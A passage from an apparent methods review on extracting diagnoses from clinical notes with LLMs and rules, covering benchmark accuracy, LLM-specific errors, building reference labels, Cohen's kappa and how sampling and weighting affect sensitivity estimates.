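| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.5% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.4% | 80.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 100% | 15.1% | 26.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed about a third of the labelled conditions and Llama 3.3 70B about a quarter, although their F-scores were almost the same. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a very small model, found all of them because it answered "yes" to almost every question. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but less extreme result from Calgary, where the smallest model tested had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a positive predictive value of 0.4.

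Among the models that anyone can download, larger ones had much higher precision but only slightly higher sensitivity. Newer ones had higher precision and lower sensitivity. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, found 58.4% of conditions, while its predecessor Qwen 2 72B found 68.5%. A hospital that upgrades to a newer model could therefore miss more patients.

Almost all of the 46 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Some of the apparent misses may also be label errors, because only one person labelled each note. A medical student labelled the notes from one institution and a first-year radiology resident labelled those from the other, and a senior radiologist checked only a sample. The prompt did not specify whether past conditions counted, which may have caused further disagreements.

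The averages also don't show the large differences between conditions. Claude and GPT models had F-scores of about 93% for high blood pressure and about 77% for drug abuse, which had only nine cases.

### A newer model on multiple sclerosis notes

Hier and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken, on 100 notes about patients with multiple sclerosis. The task was to identify which of 17 signs and symptoms, such as weakness and tremor, were present in each note. A student and a senior neurologist had labelled the notes separately, and the neurologist then settled their disagreements. The table gives averages over the 17 signs and symptoms, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

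| Reader or program | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| PhenoSnap (dictionary) | 76.2% | 55.5% |
| Doc2Hpo (dictionary) | 69.4% | 56.0% |
| ClinPhen (dictionary and rules) | 58.7% | 72.3% |
| BioClinical ModernBERT (trained classifier) | 23.8% | 15.6% |
| Student | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| Neurologist | 77.6% | 92.0% |

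GPT-5.2 missed fewer features than either person. It also produced more apparent false positives (83), but on review 45 of these were probably correct and missing from the reference labels. The dictionary programs did best on features with a specific name, such as tremor, and worse on problems with walking, which may appear in a note only as a mention of a cane.

The test was harder for the other programs than for the LLMs. The dictionary programs produce detailed medical terms, which the researchers had to convert into the 17 features. For some notes, these programs gave no usable output. The trained classifier learned from only 80 notes in each round of testing, far too few for rare features.

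GPT-5.2's sensitivity is much higher than that of any leading model in the 46-model benchmark. The newer model may explain only part of the gap, because the two studies used different notes, and one covered symptoms while the other covered diagnoses.

### Errors particular to LLMs

#### Invented codes

An LLM may produce a code that doesn't exist. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* describes a test in which GPT-4o used a standard terminology to list the visible signs of disease in photographs of 27 patients. Of its 117 terms, 67 had the wrong code and 40 were not in the terminology. *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding* found a similar problem with written notes, for which LLMs sometimes generated codes that looked like official ones but were not on the official list.

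A program can catch these errors by looking up every code in the terminology, but this won't catch a real code that is wrong for the patient. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* found that the two types of error were about equally common and that adding detailed coding rules to the prompt seemed to help more than adding examples.

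Another approach is to search the terminology first and have the LLM choose a code from the results. *Large language models as medical code selectors* reports a test of this approach with 33 LLMs. Most invented almost no codes, but the study did not test whether choosing from search results was the reason. Some models still chose a code when the text was unintelligible.

#### Unsupported inferences

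Hier and colleagues found four errors in which GPT-5.2 inferred a symptom from a drug. In one, it recorded spasticity, a form of muscle stiffness, because a doctor had prescribed baclofen, which treats it. Twelve errors were based on other weak evidence, such as a place on a therapist's waiting list. Another 16 involved negated or resolved symptoms, including a note that stated "No ataxia". LLMs can therefore still misread negation, the problem that NegEx addressed in 2001.

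Inference can also be useful, as in the 2008 obesity challenge, where systems had to detect conditions that the summaries only implied. The prompt should state whether a drug or test result is enough to count as a diagnosis. Hier and colleagues suggest forbidding inference from drugs alone, but they did not test whether this would lower sensitivity.

#### Missing and unreadable answers

In the 46-model benchmark, about 4% of answers were missing because the model refused, returned nothing or gave no clear "yes" or "no". GPT-4 had 94 missing answers, and 87 of them came from three notes that were too long for it.

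Mukherjee and colleagues left missing answers out of their main results. Counting them as errors made little difference to 42 of the models, but it lowered the F-score of one early Qwen model from 58.7% to 5.4%. In routine use, a missing answer becomes a missed diagnosis unless the software flags it for a person to check.

Software can force an LLM to keep to the required format by blocking any output that would break it, but the answer can still be wrong. Miklitz and colleagues used this method and obtained a usable result for every report.

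### Changes in prompt, model and answer options

Two teams that use LLMs for the same task may get different data. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) measured how much the data extracted from hospital discharge summaries varied across three prompts and two sizes of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.4-nano. The prompts asked for the same information in different words. Murin set the models to give their most likely output each time, so random variation does not explain the differences.

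One task was to choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Changing the prompt changed the larger model's answer for about one note in eight, and the smaller model's for between a quarter and a third of notes. Switching models while keeping the prompt the same changed the answer for almost half of the 1,500 notes. Vague categories such as "other" caused much of the disagreement, whereas changing the prompt rarely changed the answer for sharply defined conditions such as a blood clot in the lung.

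The models also marked 17 items, including acute kidney injury and shock, as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Of the disagreements between prompts, 69% were between "no" and "not documented", and 2% were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" with "not documented" raised the typical kappa between prompts from 0.68 to 0.91 for the larger model. A team that only needs a list of patients with a condition can safely merge the two answers, because neither puts a patient on the list. The remaining disagreements, mostly between "yes" and "not documented", would change the list.

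Murin did not compare the output with human labels, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy. Three prompts can agree on the same wrong answer. But the results show that a team can't assume its accuracy will stay the same after it changes models. Murin advises teams to keep one fixed version of the model and to repeat their checks if they have to replace it.

Hier and colleagues also varied their prompt and describe the effect as modest. They used only ten notes, too few to show that wording doesn't matter, and average sensitivity still ranged from 58% to 67% depending on the settings.

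### Combining rules and LLMs

Many systems combine rules with LLMs. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital into tables. Their software first splits each summary into sections. Rules handle simple sections, such as where the patient went after discharge, and an LLM handles complex ones, such as past medical history. For discharge diagnoses, the software tries rules first and calls an LLM only if the result fails a check. If the LLM's output fails the final checks, the software prompts it again.

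Processing all the summaries cost about €1,895, or less than one cent each. Adding rules saved only 14.5% compared with using LLMs for everything, so cost is a weak reason to add them when the LLM is this cheap. Three doctors compared samples of the LLM output with the original text. They rated 97.1% of items correct for discharge diagnoses and 95.2% for past medical history. The lowest figure was 92.2%, for test results. These accuracy figures do not separate missed diagnoses from wrong ones, and the doctors did not review the output of the rules. Schwethelm and colleagues also found that adding instructions to a prompt could make the output worse, because the models began to apply exceptions to straightforward cases.

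Other designs require several programs to agree. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that selects notes by keyword, passes them to two LLM classifiers with different instructions, and accepts a finding only if both report it. This should reduce false positives, but the losses at each step multiply, as in a rule-based system. The keyword filter also brings back the original weakness of rules, because a note that describes a finding only in unlisted wording never reaches the LLMs.

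*Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records* describes a different arrangement, in which three LLMs assign codes separately and a fourth reviews them. Agreement between methods can also help a team decide which notes people should read. In the Crohn's disease study, the rules and GPT-4 agreed on 95% of notes about disease around the anus, and all of those shared answers were correct, so a reviewer could have concentrated on the other 5%. When they classified whole patients, however, the two methods agreed on 89%, and about a third of the patients they both marked as having the condition did not have it.

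Several systems require the LLM to quote the words that support each finding. Miklitz and colleagues required an exact quotation for every item so that a clinician could check it without rereading the whole report. Mukherjee and colleagues used software to confirm that the quoted words appeared in the note. This catches invented quotations, but "No ataxia" would pass the check as evidence for ataxia, so a person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the finding. Quotations don't help with missed diagnoses, because the model gives none when it finds nothing. Hier and colleagues could therefore review GPT-5.2's 83 apparent false positives but not its 22 misses.

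## Making the reference standard: manual annotation and its errors

A program's measured accuracy depends on the people who labelled the notes as well as on the program. If they overlook a diagnosis that the program finds, its correct finding counts as a false positive. If they and the program both overlook a diagnosis, nobody counts the miss.

To limit such errors, a team defines what counts as a case, writes instructions, trains the annotators and tries the instructions on pilot notes. Two people then label each note independently, and someone resolves their disagreements. The team keeps the test notes away from the developers.

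### Defining the case

Before anyone reads a note, the team has to decide whether the labels should record what the notes state or what the patient actually has. The two can differ for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Clostridioides difficile Infection in a Romanian Tertiary Care Hospital* (Vlad, Vlad et al., 2026) used keyword rules to extract diagnoses and treatments from the records of patients with a bowel infection. The rules recorded sepsis whenever the word appeared in a record. The current medical definition requires signs of organ failure, but the notes seldom included the measurements needed to check this. The data therefore show whose notes mentioned sepsis, and some of those patients may not have met the definition.

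Different reference standards answer different questions:

| Source of the labels | Question answered |
|---|---|
| The notes that the program reads | Did the program find what the notes state? |
| The full record, including test results and scans | Did the program find what the record supports? |
| A source outside the notes, such as a blood test or a death register | Did the program find the patients who have the condition? |

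Suppose breathing tests show that a patient has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but no note mentions it. A program that reads only notes has made no error by the first standard but has missed a case by the other two. If a note wrongly states that a patient has COPD, extracting the diagnosis is correct by the first standard but a false positive by the third.

Developers need the first standard to find faults in their program, while researchers who want to know how many patients they are missing need the second or third. Outside sources have errors too. A death register, for example, repeats any mistake the doctor made on the certificate.

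### Instructions, training and pilots

Instructions have to specify how much annotators may infer. Otherwise, one annotator may infer diabetes from an insulin prescription while another does not. In *Evaluation of Natural Language Processing for the Identification of Crohn Disease–Related Variables*, software specialists and clinicians wrote the guidelines together. Annotators answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient currently or previously had Crohn's disease, and could not infer a "yes". *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records* describes a similar ban on inferring psychiatric diagnoses. A team could also allow inference, as the 2008 obesity challenge did for its "intuitive" judgments.

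Annotators also need examples of borderline wording. South and colleagues, who annotated notes about inflammatory bowel disease, found that "colitis" probably meant this disease but could mean another inflammation of the colon. "AS" probably stood for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis, but could also mean aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that is common in older veterans. "Steroids" alone did not indicate any particular disease.

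The invented instructions below are for a study of documented chronic kidney disease (CKD).

| Wording in the note | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "CKD stage 3" | Yes | The note states the diagnosis |
| "Haemodialysis three times a week, long term" | Yes | The team has decided that long-term dialysis counts |
| "?CKD, repeat bloods" | Suspected | The doctor is unsure |
| "eGFR 42" (a measure of kidney function) | No | Annotators may not infer the diagnosis from a test |
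| "Mother has CKD" | No | The condition is someone else's |

A pilot shows which cases the instructions fail to cover. South and colleagues revised their instructions over several pilots. Annotators also get better with practice, so their first labels may be less reliable. *Text-mining clinically relevant cancer biomarkers for curation into the CIViC database*, which labelled sentences about cancer genetics, discarded the first 100 for this reason. It also split a difficult task in two, and agreement on the easier half, finding genetic variants, then reached an average F-score of 0.95.

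### Duplicate labels and disagreements

Two annotators should label each note without seeing each other's answers, but this takes a lot of time. South and colleagues' annotation of 316 notes took 28 hours, or about five minutes per note. Many teams therefore have only some of the notes labelled twice. In the Crohn's disease validation study, two people independently read 15 of the 100 records from each hospital. That gives a rough estimate of agreement, but nobody will notice if the only reader of one of the other 85 records overlooks a diagnosis.

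The way a team resolves disagreements affects which errors remain:

- **A third person decides.** In *SemClinBr*, a set of annotated Portuguese clinical texts, an experienced adjudicator could delete labels but not add any, so a condition that both annotators had missed stayed missing. The team also excluded documents with low agreement. This probably left easier documents, on which any program would score better.
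- **A fixed rule decides.** South and colleagues kept every item that either annotator had marked. This recovers items that one person overlooked, but also keeps items that one person marked by mistake.
- **One of the annotators decides.** In the multiple sclerosis study by Hier and colleagues, the student and the neurologist disagreed on 165 of 1,700 labels. The neurologist reread these, kept the original neurologist label in 93 cases and accepted the student's in 72. The neurologist's own accuracy score is therefore partly a comparison with labels that the neurologist chose. Hier and colleagues acknowledge that an independent committee would have been better.

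Once the labels are final, the team should keep the test set hidden from developers. If developers look at its notes and change a rule or a prompt to fix the errors they see, the score no longer shows how well the program will do on new notes. The test set should also exclude pilot notes, because the team adjusted its instructions to fit them. The number of notes the test set needs depends partly on how rare the condition is.

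### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will sometimes agree by chance, especially if both nearly always answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each gave the same number of "yes" answers but placed them at random. In the multiple sclerosis study, the student recorded falls in 11 of 100 notes and the neurologist in 10. By chance, both would say "yes" in 0.11 × 0.10 = 1.1% of notes and "no" in 0.89 × 0.90 = 80.1%, so expected agreement is 81.2%. They actually agreed on 97%, which gives a kappa of (0.97 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.84.

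The table compares falls with two other features. The published totals are enough to work out the individual counts.

| | Weakness | Falls | Overactive reflexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both said yes | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Only the student said yes | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the neurologist said yes | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Both said no | 49 | 88 | 94 |
| Observed agreement | 79% | 97% | 94% |
| Expected agreement | 51.8% | 81.2% | 94.1% |
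| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 | −0.02 |

The two readers agreed in 94% of notes on whether overactive reflexes were present, but they never both recorded them in the same note. A reader who always answered "no" would have agreed with the neurologist in 95% of notes. High raw agreement is therefore very little evidence that annotators can recognise a rare condition.

Kappa can depend on a single note. If the student's one "yes" had been for one of the five notes the neurologist marked "yes", kappa would have been 0.32 instead of −0.02. Publishing the four counts lets readers see how little evidence there is.

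Kappa also requires a count of the cases in which both annotators said "no". When annotators mark phrases in running text, there is no obvious way to count the phrases that both left unmarked. South and colleagues therefore treated one annotator's marks as the reference and calculated an F-score, which was 0.83 for diagnoses and 0.61 for signs and symptoms.

Low agreement often means that the question is unclear. In a study by South and colleagues, two clinicians agreed well on whether a note contained anything relevant to bowel disease (kappa 0.87), but hardly at all on whether the reason for care was acute, chronic or unknown (kappa 0.06). Scoring a program against such labels is pointless, so the team should rewrite the question or drop it.

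### When annotators agree and are wrong

High agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct, because two people can make the same mistake. If the instructions for the kidney study didn't mention dialysis, both annotators might label every dialysis patient "no" and still have a perfect kappa of 1.

Tired annotators may also overlook the same features. Hier and colleagues did no further checks on the 1,535 labels on which their two annotators agreed. Their later review of GPT-5.2's apparent false positives suggests that the reference standard lacked 45 features. One was "spastic paraparesis", which means stiffness and weakness in both legs and so supports two of the study's categories. They suggest that annotators are likely to miss features when reading whole notes for 17 of them at once.

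The published counts imply that the reference standard contained 284 features. If all 45 additions are real, it had missed at least 14% of the true total. This is a minimum because nobody searched for features that both the annotators and GPT-5.2 had missed. The share could be below 14% if some additions are wrong, since the reviewers saw the model's evidence for each feature and may have been too willing to accept it.

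### Hiding the program's output

Annotators should read the whole note. Checking only what a program flagged is enough to estimate positive predictive value, but not sensitivity, because it can't reveal missed cases.

Annotators should also work without seeing the program's output, since it may influence them. Shah judged his own program, the Freetext Matching Algorithm, on a screen that displayed its output. He also counted the diagnoses it missed, but a second reader who had not seen the output might have found more. Shah and colleagues list as a limitation that he both developed and assessed the program.

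*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of LLM suggestions on annotation in an experiment with 410 online workers. The workers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions tended to adopt them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. LLMs also scored higher when they were evaluated against the assisted labels. The suggestions did not save time. In the main experiment, workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the increase may partly reflect an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

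The themes were subjective, and clinicians looking for a named disease may be less easily influenced. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) had pathologists label 893 cancer and other pathology reports with suggestions from an LLM, and 196 of the same reports without them. Kappa differed by 0.015 on average, and they concluded that the suggestions had not systematically influenced the labels. This is reassuring when experts are extracting well-defined facts. But an average over many items can hide a larger effect on a few difficult ones, and the study's final reference standard came from the assisted labels.

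Annotators can benefit from an LLM without seeing its answers first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their writers, annotators saw the LLM's labels only after recording their own, and then found some examples they had overlooked. A clinical team that does this should keep the original labels so that it can report how much the second look changed them.

### Errors in existing data

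Many teams take their reference standard from data that hospital or research staff have already entered by hand. This saves work, but those staff may have followed different instructions or been in a hurry.

Vlad and colleagues compared their rules with earlier manual coding of 144 records. The manual coders had recorded chronic kidney disease in only 2 patients, while the rules flagged 32, including one of those 2. Measured against the manual codes, the rules had a positive predictive value of 3.1% and a kappa of 0.03. The researchers then reread the 31 records that only the rules had flagged. Most explicitly mentioned chronic kidney disease, one of its stages or dialysis, so the manual coding was mainly at fault and the researchers kept the results from the rules.

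The manual coding looked better for other conditions. It recorded cancer in 90 patients, compared with 52 for the rules, probably because the keyword list lacked many names of specific tumours. For urinary tract infection, it recorded 113 patients, compared with 48 for the rules. The researchers suggest that some infections appeared in the records only as abnormal urine tests. If the coders counted those, they were inferring diagnoses while the rules searched for documented ones, and the low agreement partly reflects different case definitions.

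*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used an international research database as its reference. Study nurses and physicians had entered up to 61 items for each patient with prostate cancer, and an LLM tried to extract the same items from German notes. For the ten patients in the test set, a medical physicist checked the entries and corrected about 7.5% of them. Most corrections were to the dates of diagnosis and of an assessment of how well the patient could manage daily life. Even a perfect program would have appeared wrong about 7.5% of the time if it had been compared with the uncorrected entries.

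An error in the reference doesn't mean the program was right. In the development data, the LLM gave a date for that assessment in 24 cases where the database had none. The notes contained a date in 23 of these cases, but the LLM's date was correct in only 14. The medical physicist's decision was also final, so nobody checked the corrections.

### Why rereading only the disagreements inflates accuracy

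When a team finds errors in its reference standard and rereads only the records where the program and the labels disagree, correcting the labels can only raise the program's scores or leave them unchanged. Each disagreement already counts against the program, so rereading the record either confirms the error or removes it. Records where the program and the annotator made the same mistake are not reread and still count as correct.

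The table shows an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| | Annotator and program say yes | Only the annotator | Only the program | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition (100) | 70 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Patients without it (900) | 5 | 0 | 10 | 885 |

Suppose an expert rereads the 30 disagreements and judges each one correctly. The five true cases that only the program found then count as true positives.

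| Program judged against | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 75 of 90 (83.3%) | 75 of 90 (83.3%) |
| Labels corrected for disagreements | 80 of 95 (84.2%) | 80 of 90 (88.9%) |
| The truth | 75 of 100 (75.0%) | 75 of 90 (83.3%) |

Both scores were already at or above their true values, and the expert's corrections raised them further, even though every correction was right. The expert never saw the ten cases that both had missed or the five patients both had wrongly labelled.

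Corrections can bring a score closer to the truth if the original labels were very poor, as they were for kidney disease in Romania. But the procedure can't show whether the corrected score has overshot the true one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts generally advise against retesting only the discordant results because this gives biased estimates.

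The effect can be large. In the multiple sclerosis study, GPT-5.2 had a positive predictive value of 76%, calculated from the published counts with all features pooled. Counting the 45 probably valid findings as correct would raise it to 89%. Hier and colleagues described these findings but left their main scores unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a laboratory test for joint infections, does the same. A team that wants to correct its scores should also reread a random sample of the records on which the program and the annotators agreed.

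### Can an LLM make the reference standard?

LLMs can label notes cheaply and without fatigue, and GPT-5.2 missed fewer features in the multiple sclerosis notes than either person did. However, if an LLM's labels are the reference standard, even a small rate of false positives in them can make a good program look poor.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for programs that interpret medical images, with an LLM supplying the reference labels from radiology reports. In one simulation, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had a disease. The LLM labelled all of them correctly, but its specificity was 90%, so it also labelled 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as having the disease. A perfect program would find only the 1,000 real cases, so its sensitivity, measured against the LLM's 1,900 positive labels,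 would appear to be 53%. The paper's abstract attributes this result to a specificity of 95%, but the correct figure is 90%.

In general, a perfect program's apparent sensitivity equals the positive predictive value of the labels. The same arithmetic gives the other rows in this table, which assumes that the labels include every true case.

| Patients with the disease | Specificity of the labels | False labels per 10,000 patients | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect program |
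|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 700 | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 900 | 53% |
| 10% | 95% | 450 | 69% |
| 10% | 99% | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 50% |

Human labels with the same error rates would cause the same problem. Measured against GPT-5.2's labels in the multiple sclerosis study, a perfect program would appear to have a sensitivity of 76%, or 89% if all 45 disputed findings were valid.

The simulation assumes that the LLM and the program make errors independently. This is plausible when one reads reports and the other analyses images, but much less so when both read the same notes, because an ambiguous abbreviation or a pasted diagnosis may mislead both. Shared errors count as agreement and raise the program's score. In the extreme case, an LLM tested against its own labels will look almost perfect. LLM labels can therefore make a program look worse or better than it is, and the scores alone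 don't show which.

A team that knows the sensitivity and specificity of its labels can correct for their errors mathematically, although the simplest corrections also assume that the errors are independent. To measure sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the notes themselves. An LLM can reduce manual annotation, for example by labelling the training data or pointing out possible omissions after annotators have finished, but the final test still needs labels that people made without its help.

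## Which notes to check, and how many

A hospital can run a program on every record, but people have time to label only a few hundred or a few thousand. The records they choose determine which errors they can count.

### Why checking flagged patients is not enough

The easiest check is to read the records of the patients the program flagged and count how many have the condition. This gives the positive predictive value but can't reveal missed cases, because those are all among the patients it didn't flag. According to *Validity of algorithms for identifying five chronic conditions in MedicineInsight*, an evaluation of Australian GP data, many studies check only flagged patients anyway. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) describes the same problem in LLM tools that first search a patient's record for relevant passages and may fail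 to retrieve a diagnosis.

Researchers sometimes mislabel the result of such a check. Mull, Stolzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Novel methodology to measure pre-procedure antimicrobial prophylaxis*, searched US veterans' records for antibiotics given before operations to fit pacemakers and similar devices. In a validation sample, the program was right about 48 of the 50 operations it had flagged, and the team reported this positive predictive value as a sensitivity of 96%. Their list of errors implies that the program missed antibiotics in 40 of the 50 unflagged operations they checked.

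### Weighting each group by its size

Sensitivity requires a random sample of unflagged records, scaled up to the whole unflagged group:

estimated misses = unflagged patients × (misses found / unflagged records read)

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + estimated misses).

If the team read only some of the flagged records, it scales up the true positives in the same way. If it sampled several unflagged groups separately, it estimates the misses in each group and adds the estimates. Statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

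Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give an invented example with 1,100 patients.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 1,000 |
| Records read | 50 | 50 |
| Cases found | 49 | 3 |
| Patients represented by each record | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated cases | 98 | 60 |

The weighted sensitivity is 98 / 158, or 62%. Pooling the 100 records without weighting would give 49 / 52, or 94%. This distortion is called verification bias.

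The size of the error depends on how the groups compare with the sample. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), Tang, Blasingame and colleagues simulated 162 situations in which a team reads every flagged record and a sample of the others. Pooling overestimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and underestimated specificity by 38. Weighting reduced the error in sensitivity to about half a point.

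Pooling can also make a program look worse than it is. Mull and colleagues' program flagged 16,606 of 18,903 operations, so the unflagged group was small. Pooling the 100 operations they checked, 50 from each group, gives a sensitivity of 48 / 88, or 55%. Weighting the results by group size gives about 90%, if both sets of 50 were random samples.

Weighting can't correct the bias in a sample that the team chose for convenience. In another simulation by Tang and colleagues, cases were slightly more likely than non-cases to have their charts read, and the weighted estimates of sensitivity were too low.

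### How many unflagged records?

Suppose a program searches the records of 100,000 patients and flags 1,000 patients. The team reads the records of all 1,000 and finds that 900 have the condition. For the program's sensitivity to be at least 90%, it can have missed no more than 100 patients with the condition, because 900 / (900 + 100) = 90%. Those 100 would be among the 99,000 unflagged patients, or one in 990.

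Reading 100 unflagged records is almost useless here. Even if the program had missed 500 patients, which would put its sensitivity at 64%, a sample of 100 would have a 60% chance of containing none of them.

If a random sample of n unflagged patients' records contains no missed cases, the share of missed cases among all unflagged patients is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no missed cases in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and gave it for samples of more than 30.

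With 100 records and no misses, the upper limit is 3%, or 2,970 missed patients, so sensitivity could be as low as 23%. With 3,000 records and no misses, the limit is 0.1%, or 99 patients, which is just enough to show a sensitivity of 90%. In general, the number of records needed is

n ≈ 3 × unflagged patients / misses allowed.

The 3 becomes 4.7 if the sample contains one miss and 6.3 if it contains two. The table applies this to the same 100,000 patients.

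| Sensitivity to be shown | Misses allowed | Records needed if none is a miss | If one is a miss | If two are misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 225 | 1,300 | 2,100 | 2,800 |
| 90% | 100 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,200 |
| 95% | 47 | 6,300 | 10,000 | 13,300 |

The team has to choose a row and a column before it starts. If it reads 3,000 records, finds a miss and then decides to continue to 4,700, it has given itself two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

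A good program can easily fail this test. If its true sensitivity is 95%, it has missed about 47 patients, and the chance that 3,000 random records include none of them is only 24%. A team that expects 95% sensitivity and wants to prove at least 90% should plan for a larger sample and allow for a few misses in it.

In *A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (Wang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), reviewers took a median of 7 minutes per patient to read the notes, using software that highlighted relevant words. At that rate, 3,000 patients would take about 350 hours, which may be why so many teams check only the flagged patients.

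Labelling errors like those Chavoshi and colleagues simulated are a particular problem in such a large group. If a reader wrongly labels one in 1,000 unflagged records as a case, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three false misses, which represent 99 patients in the whole group. A program that had missed nobody would then appear to have a sensitivity of 90%.

### Confidence intervals

When a team has read every flagged record, all the uncertainty in sensitivity comes from the estimated number of misses. The team can calculate a confidence interval for the share of misses among unflagged patients, multiply both ends by the size of that group, and put the results into the formula for sensitivity.

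The interval is often much wider than the number of records suggests, because it depends on a handful of misses. Bhasin and colleagues report a weighted sensitivity of 62% with an interval of 55% to 68%, which is far too narrow for an estimate based on three misses in 50 records. Their interval for the share of unflagged patients without the condition is 83.8% to 97.9%, which implies between 21 and 162 misses and a sensitivity between 38% and 82%.

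Tang and colleagues could measure the error in such estimates because they had read the charts of all 3,336 patients in a breast cancer cohort at Duke University's hospitals. They tested a program that used codes to detect whether the cancer had come back. Of the 2,503 patients with enough follow-up, 108 had a recurrence within three years, and the program's true sensitivity was 63%. The researchers then simulated reading only the flagged charts and 125 random unflagged ones, and repeated this 500 times. The sensitivity estimates were close to 63% on average, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 45% to 87%.

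When a sample contains no misses, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team had proved that the program misses nobody. Tang and colleagues instead use an exact upper limit, which also accounts for the finite size of the unflagged group. They allow a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of the 5% in the rule of three. By that stricter standard, finding no misses in 3,000 records in the invented example shows only that sensitivity is at least 88%.

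They also describe how to plan the sample. If the program gives each patient a probability of having the condition, the sum of the probabilities for unflagged patients is a rough forecast of the number of missed cases. The team can then calculate the expected width of the interval for several sample sizes and choose the smallest that is precise enough. The forecast will be too low if the program assigns probabilities near zero to patients whose notes use wording it doesn't recognise.

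### An audit of 100 summaries

Vishwanathan, Wasserthal and colleagues (2026) show how much weighting can change a published result in *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*. They wanted to establish the usual size of the brain's ventricles (fluid-filled spaces) at different ages, so they had to exclude patients with dementia, cognitive decline or certain brain diseases. An LLM at the University Hospital Basel read 210,761 clinical summaries in two steps. It removed most of them using a short, general question, then used more specific questions to identify 7,037 summaries with a reason for exclusion.

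A radiology resident checked 100 summaries and considered 45 of them positive. The LLM had flagged 43 of those 45, so the paper reports a sensitivity of 96%. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| LLM's decision | Summaries | Checked | Positive according to the resident | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative at the first step | 192,829 | 25 | 2 | 15,426 |
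| Negative at the second step | 10,895 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | 7,037 | 50 | 43 | 6,052 |

Weighted by group size, sensitivity is 6,052 / 21,478, or about 28%. Half the checks were of the 3% of summaries that the LLM had flagged. Only a quarter were of the first group, which contains 91% of the summaries, so each of the two misses found there represents about 7,700 summaries.

The 28% is very uncertain. An exact 95% interval for 2 out of 25 is 1% to 26%, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 11% and 76%, even without counting the uncertainty in the other two groups. The calculation also assumes that the resident received a random selection from each group, but Vishwanathan and colleagues call the sample "pragmatic" and do not describe how they picked the summaries within each group. The audit therefore can't establish that the LLM missed most of the relevant summaries, but it doesn't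 support a sensitivity of 96% either.

The problem is hard to see in other measures. After weighting, the share of negative summaries that were truly negative falls only from the reported 96% to 92%, and specificity rises from 87% to 99.5%.

The effect on the study's patients was probably smaller than 28% suggests. The team excluded a patient if any summary was positive, and there were about 42 summaries for every scan, so a patient with dementia whom the LLM missed in one summary may well have been excluded because of another. To find out, the team would have to sample patients it had kept and read all their summaries.

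The same paper includes a simpler check that needs no weights. Without seeing the LLM's answers, a doctor read 471 brain scan reports chosen at random from the 9,622 it had screened. The LLM had detected 53 of 58 strokes (91%) and 18 of 22 tumours and other space-occupying lesions (82%). Random sampling worked here because the findings were fairly common. Bhasin and colleagues point out that for a disease with a prevalence of 2%, 500 random charts would contain only about ten cases. If the program found nine of them, the confidence interval for sensitivity would still extend down to about 60%.

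### Reading more of the likely misses

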